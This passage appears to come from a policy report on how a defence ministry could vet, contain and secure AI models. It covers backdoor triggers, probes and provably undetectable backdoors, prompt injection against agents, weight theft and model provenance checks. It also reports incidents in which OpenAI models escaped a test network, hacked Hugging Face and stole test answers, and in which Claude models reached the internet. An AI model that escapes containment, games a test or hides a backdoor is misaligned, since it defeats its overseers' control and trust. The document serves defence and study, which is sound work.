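Three billion tests would take almost a year at ten seconds each, with a thousand running at once. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the trigger on each test is optimistic, because an attacker who picks four random words from a list of 10,000 has ten million billion possible phrases.

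This calculation is too pessimistic if the model also reacts to phrases that resemble the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. If a thousand variants work, the share of phrases that trigger the behaviour rises from one in a billion to one in a million, and a million tests have a 63 per cent chance of finding one. But a careful attacker can prevent this. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept behaving normally when given a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger.

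The tester must also notice the failure. Gibberish is obvious, but a summary that leaves out one artillery battery looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Looking for the trigger

A tester can do much better by thinking about how the enemy would use the backdoor. The enemy needs a trigger that it can deliver to the model at the right moment but that will not appear in acceptance tests. For a summariser, that could be a phrase in a document left for Indian troops to find, or a date after a war has begun. For a drone's target recogniser, it could be a strip of tape on a vehicle roof.

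The ministry can write pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected detail, as CrowdStrike did. One pair in which only the year changed would have exposed the *Sleeper Agents* models. Weak effects need more tests. Confirming a difference between 19 and 27.2 per cent takes about 410 tests of each version, by the formula for the switching drill.

Paired tests catch only triggers that somebody thinks of. Researchers have built backdoors triggered by several short strings scattered across a conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning the model, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A ministry that tests a downloaded model thoroughly and then fine-tunes it might therefore trigger the hidden behaviour after testing. It should repeat all the tests on the fine-tuned version.

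Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, can look for a backdoor without a guess at what triggers it. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, so the scanner lets the model write freely and looks for strings that recur in its output. It then ranks them by how strangely the model's attention and answers change when they are present. In tests on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It works mainly on triggers that are fixed phrases, and it is not guaranteed to find a backdoor.

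A separate test of the scanner's central idea went badly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted backdoor that responded to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 short texts, only one was related to the subject, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The trigger was a manner of writing rather than a fixed phrase, which probably explains much of the difference in results. A clean scan is therefore some evidence that a careless attacker has not planted a backdoor, but it should not reassure anyone who fears an intelligence service.

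### Reading the model's internal activity

A model produces long lists of numbers as it turns its input into an output. Engineers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the pattern these numbers form when the model is about to misbehave. The ministry would then watch for somebody using the trigger, without having to find the trigger in advance.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes have detected controlled sleeper-agent models with a score above 99 per cent. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen normal one. Some of these probes were trained on examples that contained no information about the trigger. An attacker who knew which probe the ministry used could train the backdoor to evade it, and a probe made for one family of models may fail on another.

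Researchers at Inria in Paris obtained similar results in *LLM Forensics* (2026). They used models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched into French or German after a fixed phrase. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. Switching off certain features suppressed the behaviour, though the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response. Unlike a ministry checking a model, the researchers knew the triggers from the start.

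Even a very good probe raises many false alarms. If officers make 5,000 requests a day and the probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, someone has to examine 50 harmless requests every day, perhaps for years, before a real case appears. Staff will tire and start approving flagged requests without checking them properly.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words could shorten that work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity and a second to rebuild the activity from the description. If the second model can rebuild it accurately, the description must have captured much of the information in it. Auditing software that used this tool was better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than software without it,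 and could succeed without seeing the training data. The Anthropic team released versions for popular open models, so a ministry can try the method on a model it has downloaded.

Anthropic used this tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. But Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), considers it increasingly urgent to improve and evaluate methods that monitor a model's internal activity. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker check. Anthropic has the weights, the training data and the engineers who made the model, so a defence ministry working on somebody else's model should expect less from the same tools.

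None of this is possible through an API, because the customer sees only the answers. The developer could run the probes for the ministry, but the developer is one of the parties the ministry needs to check.

### Comparing two models

The ministry can also give the same input to a second model from an unrelated developer and examine the cases where they disagree. A backdoor in one is unlikely to exist in the other, unless both learned from the same poisoned web pages.

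Comparing models is easy when the answers are short. If one recogniser labels a vehicle a tank and another labels it a truck, the software can hold the decision for a person, if one is available. Summaries are harder to compare. The two models in the switching drill missed 4 and 7 per cent of the important facts. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 10 per cent of those facts, or about 40 in a morning's batch of 400. Officers would have to check all 40 to find a single deliberate omission. They might reasonably do this only for reports behind an important decision.

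A ministry can compare a fine-tuned model with the original to see what fine-tuning changed, including the effects of anything a contractor slipped into the training examples. But this comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

### Why some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical test can find a backdoor. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant digits of any application so that the model approves it.

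One of their methods works on any model and uses digital signatures, short codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The dishonest company adds a check to the model that tests whether the unimportant digits in an application are a valid signature of the rest of it. If they are, the model gives the answer the company wants. A tester who can only send in applications would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. Even seeing several working triggers would not help the tester make another.

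That method hides the backdoor only from someone who cannot look inside the model. The other method works even under full inspection, but this has been proved only for two simple kinds of model. The company trains the model honestly on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start of training, which look random to anyone without the key. Even an inspector who has the weights, the data and the random numbers has no efficient way to distinguish the result from a model without a backdoor.

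Both proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions. The signature proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures. The other assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of them about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions to protect data, but nobody has proved them.

The results apply to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so they are more relevant to a drone's target recogniser than to a summariser. No proof shows that ordinary training can hide such a backdoor in a language model with billions of weights. But it would be unwise to depend on this, because a supplier is not limited to ordinary training. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic check into the weights of a language model.

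A defender's prospects are better when the attacker can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026) notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that training a model on poisoned examples teaches it which inputs are triggers. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this argument. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

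However, the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and a ministry usually has none until after an incident. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who rig the random numbers, edit the weights or design their training texts around the secret key. It therefore gives a ministry more hope against strangers who poison web data than against a dishonest supplier. This is a strong argument for knowing who trained a model, and a fair one for using Indian models in the most sensitive roles.

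### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove hidden behaviour from a model without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program P adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, and an enemy knows which ones. Instead of asking it for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u and asks for

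(x + u) + (y − u)

in three separate steps. The random number cancels out, so the answer should be the same. But the program never sees x and y together, and the enemy's carefully chosen input becomes three random ones. Each step fails 15 per cent of the time, so at least one fails in about 39 per cent of attempts. If the user repeats the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 1 per cent. The user has removed the danger without learning which inputs were bad.

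This works because addition has a simple structure that lets the user rearrange the question. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the true answers nearly follow certain simple rules, such as a linear formula or a short decision tree. Summarising forty patrol reports or recognising a tank under a net follows no such rule. The method could help with some narrow military models, such as one that predicts fuel use from distance and load, but no version exists yet for language models.

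The 2022 paper discusses more general remedies, each with a limitation. The buyer could require proof that the developer ran the training correctly, using random numbers the buyer supplied. This suits a ministry that trains its own design on another party's machines, but it is much harder when the supplier also provides the expertise. Further training can disrupt a backdoor, but signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can blur a trigger, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the trigger is, and a supplier who expects the noise can make the trigger larger.

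Practical methods have had some success, though without any proof. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that one form of adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts, improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the triggers. A ministry could add this training to its fine-tuning at modest cost, but would then have to check that the model still summarised as well as before.

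### Limiting what the model can do

A ministry that cannot prove a model has no hidden behaviour can still limit the harm the model could do by restricting its access. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) notes that an AI system with more access can do more harm, and that the limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood. Restricting access does not depend on those methods, because the model cannot use permissions the ministry has not granted.

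The summariser only needs to read the reports an officer selects and write a page of text. If it cannot send messages, open other files or run programs, it can at worst mislead the officer, who has the originals. The software can link each sentence of the summary to its source report, which makes checking easier but does not reveal what the summary leaves out. To catch omissions, an officer should also read a few complete reports each day, chosen at random so that nobody can predict which.

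A model that defends a network needs more freedom, since it may react too slowly if it must wait for permission. The ministry could let it isolate individual laptops without approval but require a person to approve any change to the main firewall or to user accounts. Ordinary software, not the model, should enforce this limit. A backdoored model could then disrupt a few machines before somebody stopped it, which is a tolerable loss.

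The useful limits on the drone are geographical. Ordinary code can block the release of a weapon outside an area that a commander has drawn, whatever the recogniser outputs. Inside that area, a mistake by the recogniser or a backdoor in it would still be dangerous, because there may be no link to a person who could intervene. The ministry should therefore spend most of its testing money on this small model. It is also the one whose training pictures Indian engineers can realistically inspect one by one, especially if they start with the few hundred military images rather than the public ones.

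Every test described here should leave a record that lets the next tester rerun it, and India could keep these records under DRDO's framework for evaluating AI. They would give the ministry a baseline to compare the model against after each update. A sudden change in the model's answers to an old set of paired prompts is one of the easiest warning signs to check for. However, a model may still have hidden behaviour even if the tests find none.

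## Keeping secrets and model weights from leaking

Whatever an officer types into a model goes to the machine that runs it, so secrets can leak even if the model has no backdoor. The weights can also leak, which matters if the ministry has fine-tuned them on secret reports or licensed them from a developer that keeps them private. The two kinds of leak call for different defences, because weights usually fill many gigabytes and take a thief time to move, while the position of an artillery battery fits in a text message.

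### How data leaves through a model

*Stored prompts.* When an officer pastes patrol reports into a hosted model, the company hosting it receives them. Hosts commonly keep prompts for some weeks to check for abuse, and a court can order them to keep prompts longer than they promised. In May 2025 an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted until September. It did not affect customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing anything, so a ministry should ask for a contract that bars storage rather than one that promises early deletion.

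*Foreign court orders.* The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data for criminal investigations from American companies, even when the data is held in Mumbai. A corps headquarters is therefore an unlikely target, but an Indian arms supplier under investigation for bribery is a plausible one. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but that this had never happened.

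Encryption with keys that only the ministry holds protects stored files, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that data is unencrypted during computation and that the protections in commercial AI chips do not cover physical attacks. A cloud company owns both the machines and the building they are in, so a ministry can't rule out that the company could read its prompts.

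*Diagnostic reports.* When software crashes, it often saves a copy of what was in memory. On a machine that summarises patrol reports, that copy can include the reports themselves. The vendor's engineers need the file to find the fault, and many programs send it automatically. An air gap prevents this, but a well-meaning technician can still carry the file out on a disk.

In 2023 Microsoft said that Chinese hackers had probably obtained one of its signing keys in a similar way, from a crash report that had moved from an isolated network to an ordinary one. It later said it had found no such report, but its engineers evidently believed their procedures had allowed such a transfer. To avoid this kind of leak, a ministry can ask the vendor's engineer to examine the file on site, or it can reproduce the fault with invented patrol reports and send the resulting file instead.

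An AI agent can open files, read mail and run programs. It becomes dangerous when it can read secrets, reads text written by outsiders, and can send information out. A hostile instruction in an incoming email might then lead it to attach a secret file to its reply. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three abilities blocks the theft. A military assistant can most easily do without sending, since it can draft replies for a person to send. Web browsing also counts as sending, because every page request carries some information out.

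### Two failures in 2026

In October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The attack began with a fake job interview and went through an employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to Betz (2026), *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports that the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI.

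Binance rebuilt its systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials after the theft, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*. The internal AI tool used in the theft presumably had access that the thieves lacked. Binance lost money rather than documents, but an assistant that can search every file at a headquarters would be just as useful to an intruder. A military assistant should therefore have no more access than the officer using it, and that access should expire after a few hours.

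The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face in July had no direct internet access either. OpenAI (2026) explains that the test machines could reach only an internal server that fetched software packages. The models used a previously unreported flaw in that server to reach a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face's production database and took the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, so the network was the main barrier left.

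OpenAI responded with stricter controls that slow down its research. An Anthropic investigation, also from July and listed on the company's *Security* page, found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the OpenAI incident on poor isolation and the decision to disable the safeguards, and reject the popular account that the models "went rogue". They point out that any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model.

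A network with one approved connection is not air-gapped. If officials call a military system air-gapped, the ministry should ask for a list of everything that crosses its boundary, including traffic from the software update server.

Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own machines to investigate a break-in, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Break-in logs can contain passwords and maps of the network, and using a hosted model would have meant sending them to another company.

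### How hard weights are to steal

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American think tank RAND, proposed five security levels. The definitions below follow *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The last column is a suggestion for defence ministries and does not come from RAND.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | What a ministry might protect this way |
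|---|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs | Unmodified open weights, which anybody can download anyway |
| **2** | Professionals who try easy or random targets | An assistant for unclassified work |
| **3** | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Models fine-tuned on restricted files |
| **4** | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Models fine-tuned on secret reports, and licensed closed weights |
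| **5** | Most top-priority operations by those same states | Nothing yet; keep such secrets out of models |

RAND later drew up a matching set of levels for research know-how, which is harder to guard because it is in code, documents and people's heads. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from the leading laboratories, published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues to turn the top level, Level 5, into specific requirements. The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend and up to $1 billion. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and concentrates on the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

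The leading laboratories are well short of that. Anthropic's security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered criminals, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state hacking, but not state hackers using novel methods. Anthropic has since revised its policy. According to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security could not withstand sophisticated insiders or government hackers with advanced techniques. Mehta also cites a Financial Times report that assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below Level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies, said neither is fully at Level 3.

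The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency that stole weights would keep quiet. China might one day hold a stolen copy of an American model that an export order denies to India. A ministry that sends prompts to these companies should also assume that a determined state could read those prompts, although the security levels measure the protection of weights and are only a rough guide to the safety of customers' data.

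A defence ministry has some advantages over a laboratory. It already has guarded buildings and cleared staff, which a laboratory following the draft standard can only approximate with private vetting. Its engineers also don't need to test new ideas on the same machines every day. But its most likely attackers include Chinese state hackers, whom Level 3 is not meant to stop.

### What a speed limit does

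The draft standard's last line of defence is a device that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. Because the limit is in the hardware, an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. Suppose the ministry has fine-tuned a model with 105 billion weights, at one byte each, and caps the outgoing link at one megabit a second:

105 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 840,000 seconds ≈ 9.7 days

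Officers would hardly notice the cap, because a page of 500 words takes up about 3 kilobytes and the link can carry about 40 pages a second. The ministry could cut the speed to a tenth and still send four pages a second.

A thief can compress the weights before copying them out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model to about 1.15 bits per weight, and further training restored most of its ability. With that much compression, a thief could copy out the 105-billion-weight model in 34 hours.

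| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 100 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed model with a trillion weights (assumed) | 1,000 GB | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| The 105-billion-weight model | 105 GB | 9.7 days | 97 days |
| The same model, compressed | 15 GB | 34 hours | 14 days |
| Only the extra weights from fine-tuning, at half a per cent of the model | 0.5 GB | 70 minutes | 12 hours |
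| The drone's target recogniser | 10 MB | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |
| One page of a patrol report | 3 KB | 0.02 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

The limit works only if someone is watching for theft. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a fixed daily chance p of noticing the theft, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With a 10 per cent daily chance of detection, a thief would get the uncompressed model out 36 per cent of the time and the compressed one 86 per cent of the time. At the slower speed, the compressed theft would succeed 23 per cent of the time.

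Thiergart and colleagues accept that a limit on outbound data speed fails unless the model is much larger than the data that has to be sent out. The ministry's most sensitive files are small, so such a limit would not protect them well. The separate file of extra weights from fine-tuning could be copied out in an hour or two, and if the base model is public, as Sarvam 105B is, a thief needs to steal nothing else. The ministry should encrypt that file, require two people to copy it and never store it on a machine that has an outside link.

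The limit does not protect short secrets, because a 20-character map reference hidden in an ordinary summary would cross the link in less than a millisecond. Only restrictions on what the model can read and who receives its answers help protect them.

The drone's recognition model is the hardest to protect, because the enemy can pick up a crashed drone and work out which paint or netting fools it. Encrypting the weights on board delays this, but retraining the model quickly is better protection.

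If licensed weights leak, the developer may stop sending updates. Brown and colleagues found that hiding a mark in the weights takes few resources and is a fairly robust way to trace a stolen copy. A developer that marked each customer's copy differently could trace a leak to the ministry that lost it.

### What crosses an air gap

An air gap blocks hackers who have no insider and no way to get a file onto the isolated network. In 2019 the operator of India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant found malware on an office computer with internet access. The operator said the plant's control systems were on a separate network and unaffected.

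Updates, new documents and new models still have to get in, usually on removable media. The Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's disconnected uranium enrichment plant and probably got there on a USB stick. With an AI system, documents are a risk as well as software, because the summariser reads captured papers and reports from outside. Under the draft standard, everything from outside would stay in a separate area until software and, where needed, a person had checked it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing check reliably catches text that a skilled attacker has written to mislead a model.

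Staff cross the air gap every day and can carry secrets out. In 2010 the US Army analyst Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network. An AI assistant that can search all the reports could make such an insider more effective, because the insider could ask for a two-page summary of the important ones and memorise it. The retrieval software should therefore show each officer only documents they could already open, and log every question.

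The air gap also limits the ministry to models it can install, which are usually less capable than the best hosted ones. The draft standard would ban interactive programming next to the weights as well, so engineers would have to submit tested and signed code for every experiment. Rosen warns that isolating systems could slow the improvement of models. That would matter less to a ministry that fine-tunes its summariser once a year than to a laboratory trying to stay ahead.

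### Patching behind the gap

An air gap delays security fixes. A connected computer can install a fix within hours, but for a disconnected network somebody has to download it, check its signature, test it on a spare machine, carry it across and restart the system. If the ministry does this once a month and tests for a week, the average fix arrives about 22 days after its release. A weekly crossing with two days of testing would cut this to between five and six days, but it would also raise the number of crossings from 12 to 52 a year, and each one could let in a tampered file.

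The delay matters more now that AI models find software flaws faster than organisations can fix them, as Woodward and Rogoyski warn. A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Still, most of these flaws are useless to someone who can't reach the network, so an unpatched machine behind an air gap is usually safer than an unpatched one on the internet. The remaining danger is that an insider or an infected disk could exploit the network's many old flaws.

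The ministry can reduce the number of fixes it needs by removing every program that the summariser doesn't use. It can also install a one-way link, in which the outside end of an optical fibre has only a transmitter and the inside end only a receiver. Updates can then arrive daily, but nothing can return along the same fibre. A malicious update could still damage the system, so the ministry would have to keep testing each one and leave a few machines on the previous version.

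A one-way link also suits part of network defence. Logs from the military's connected computers can flow to a model on an isolated network, where an intruder on the connected side cannot read its conclusions. The link is not enough when the model has to act, because a command to cut off an infected laptop must travel in the other direction. The ministry could have a person carry out the command, which would take minutes during an attack. It could instead open a second channel that accepts only a short list of fixed commands, which would be faster but would mean the network was no longer air-gapped.

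## Verifying where a model came from

Before a technician carries a new model across an air gap, the ministry needs to know what is on the disk. The supplier can claim that the file is the one its developer released, that the model was built from certain earlier models and data, and that the developer trained it in a certain way. Each claim needs its own proof. A firm could lightly alter a Chinese model, call it Indian and sign it, and the signature would still be valid because it shows only that the file is the one the firm released.

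Developers adapt foreign models often enough that concealed origins are a practical worry. Of the 1,845 models that Korean developers published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3 per cent are built on Chinese models, 35.9 per cent on American ones and 14.9 per cent on Korean ones (Lee 2026, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*). Most developers have no reason to hide a model's origin, because the licences usually allow adaptation, but a supplier bidding for a contract reserved for domestic models does.

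### Whether the file is the one released

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually 64 characters long. Changing a single weight changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The ministry can compute the fingerprint of the file it received and compare it with the one the developer published. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website can probably replace the fingerprint beside it, so the developer also needs to sign the fingerprint with a secret key.

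Google (2023) proposed signing models in the way that companies already sign software. A usable tool followed in April 2025, when engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of a model-signing program through OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). It handles models of any format and size. The program works in three steps:

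1. It computes a fingerprint for every file in the model, since a large model comes as dozens of files, and puts them all in one list.
2. It signs the list with the developer's key.
3. On the ministry's machine, it computes the fingerprints again and checks them against the list and the signature.

The developer can sign through Sigstore, a public signing service, using an online account instead of guarding a key for years. The customer specifies the account it expects and the login provider that vouches for it, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. The program also accepts ordinary pairs of public and private keys, according to OpenSSF. Key pairs suit an air-gapped ministry better, because an officer can collect the developer's public key in person and carry it across the gap once.

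Checking a model's signature takes little longer than loading the model from disk. Developers still have to choose to sign their models, though HiddenLayer reports that Nvidia's model catalogue is adopting the signing format.

Altered models passed off as the originals are a real danger, but not yet a common one. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the real developer's. A user who had checked for the real developer's signature would have rejected it.

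A signature stops matching once anyone fine-tunes or compresses the model, because changing a file changes its fingerprint. Whoever makes the change therefore has to sign the new version and record which version it came from. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out how the industry could extend signing into tamper-proof records of a model's history.

### What the supplier lists

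An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, data and software that went into an AI system. India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, published official guidance on these lists on 9 July 2025, in version 2.0 of its *Technical Guidelines on SBOM* (2025). The new version extended earlier guidance on ordinary software to AI, hardware and cryptography. It is mainly for government and public bodies, essential services and the software industry, according to Khaitan & Co's *CERT-In's Expanded BOM Guidelines* (2025). The guidance is not legally binding, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025). The Defence Ministry would therefore have to require an AI bill of materials in its own contracts.

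For the patrol-report summariser, a supplier's bill might look like this:

| Entry | What the supplier might write | How the ministry can check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | Sarvam 105B, November 2026 weights, with fingerprints | Download the public weights and compare them |
| **Army data** | 20,000 reports with approved summaries | Compare fingerprints with the Army's own copy |
| **Bought data** | 5,000 examples from a named contractor | Read a sample and question the contractor |
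| **Software** | Names and versions of the programs used in training | Compare fingerprints with the publishers' |

The list is most useful after something goes wrong. If someone finds in 2028 that the contractor's examples contained poisoned text, the ministry can search its bills for every model trained on those examples.

However, the supplier writes the bill of materials, so the ministry cannot see any component the supplier leaves out. The ministry needs its own way to detect an undeclared base model.

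### Whether one model descends from another

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned copy tends to answer like its original. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this similarity to test, without access to the weights, whether one model was derived from another. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspected copy, the suspected original and several unrelated models, and counts how often the suspected copy gives the same next token as each of the others.

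Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, the model being tested matches the suspected original on 620 and the closest unrelated model on 540. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The comparison with unrelated models is essential because any two good models will agree on many prompts, so no fixed level of agreement proves descent.

In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of those the method identified as copies were copies, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the copies. It needs few prompts, so a test costs a few dollars. But the largest model tested had 4 billion weights, and Sarvam 105B has about 26 times as many. If the ministry tested mostly honest suppliers, a larger share of the accusations would be false, because there would be fewer real copies to find.

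If the ministry has both sets of weights, it can run a stronger test. The units inside each layer of a model can stand in any order, and the random starting weights settle that order by accident. Two models trained separately have no reason to put similar units in the same positions, while a fine-tuned copy keeps the order of its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, turns this into a statistical test. The tester measures how similar two models are, then shuffles the units of one of them, say 999 times, and measures again each time. If the unshuffled pair is more similar than all 999 shuffled ones, the chance of that happening with independent models is at most

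1 / (999 + 1) = 0.1 per cent

On 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every related pair. A dishonest supplier could defeat them by shuffling the model's units before delivery, so the researchers built another version that first matches units that respond alike. This version doesn't give an exact probability, but it still worked when the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch. Meta had made two smaller models by cutting down layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the test could identify which layers it had used.

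A developer can still get round a comparison of weights through distillation, because a model trained from random weights on another model's answers shares no units with that model. Comparing the two models' answers might show that they are similar, but it would be hard to tell whether the resemblance came from distillation or from similar training data.

### How the developer trained it

During training, a developer can save the state of its model at regular intervals, together with the data and random numbers used between saves. An auditor can then rerun the training from one checkpoint to the next and see whether the results match. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name "proof of learning", and other researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed the early checks.

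Rerunning the whole of Sarvam 105B's main training run would cost about $1 million at the rental prices assumed earlier. An auditor can save most of that by sampling. If the run consists of 1,000 stretches and the developer faked a share f of them, rerunning k chosen at random catches at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Checking 30 stretches of the run costs about $30,000 and gives the auditor a 96 per cent chance of catching a developer who faked a tenth of it, but only a 3 per cent chance of catching one who faked a single stretch. The auditor should therefore always check the first stretch as well, because if the developer started from somebody else's trained weights, the true starting point will not match the random numbers in the record.

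Rounding errors and storage make this harder. Chips add numbers in a slightly different order each time, so rounding errors differ and an honest rerun does not match the original exactly. The auditor has to tolerate small differences, which makes forgery somewhat easier. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone for 1,000 checkpoints of Sarvam 105B would fill 210 terabytes, and a full record of the training state needs several times more.

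Reading the training log takes much less compute than rerunning the training. The log records the model's error at every step, and a model with random weights should start near the error of random guessing. For a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, that error is about 12.2, the natural logarithm of 196,608. A run that starts from trained weights would normally begin far lower.

An auditor can also check whether the developer used enough computing to train the model. The South Korean start-up Upstage reports 2 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips and about 12 trillion tokens for its newest model (*Solar Open2 250B*). The model has 15 billion weights active at a time, so the usual formula, with the efficiency assumed earlier for the slower H200, gives 750,000 hours. The reported hours are therefore ample for training from scratch. A firm that reported 20,000 hours would need to explain how it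 trained such a model with so little computing. Both checks are weak alone, because a dishonest firm can invent a log or waste chips, but inventing a log that agrees with saved checkpoints and a cloud company's bills is much more work.

Secure hardware can help verify a model's origin without rerunning any computation. It relies on secret keys stored inside chips. Nvidia certifies that the keys in its recent data-centre chips are genuine. The chip can record fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and software on a protected machine can add fingerprints of the training program, the data and the finished weights. The machine then signs the whole statement, called an attestation. Anyone who trusts the chip makers' certificates can conclude that this program read this data and produced these weights.

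But a large training run uses a thousand chips or more, and the attestation has to cover all of them and the links between them. The chips' weakness against physical attacks also matters more here than when they are used to protect secrets, because the party under suspicion owns the machines.

### Chinese components in a Korean contest

South Korea had to settle these questions in public in January 2026, when its science ministry was judging five teams in its contest for home-built models. On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's entry, Solar Open 100B, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small set of scaling numbers in each layer, and found them 96.8 per cent similar in some sections, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy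 Settled*.

Upstage answered the next day. Its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 more watched online, Digital Today reported. Kim also compared the vocabularies of the two models and found about 80,000 tokens in common, or 41 per cent of Upstage's 196,000. Using Upstage's larger vocabulary as the base favours the company, since the same tokens make up 53 per cent of the Chinese model's 150,000. Both figures are below the 70 per cent that Kim described as normal for related models.

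The statistical argument was the weakest part of the accusation. Ko used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so almost any two lists of them look alike by this measure. For example, the lists (0.8, 1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives −1, which is correct because one list rises where the other falls.

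Sionic AI redid its own analysis in this way. The table gives the results from Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which added a model that its developer had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air and an unrelated one from Microsoft:

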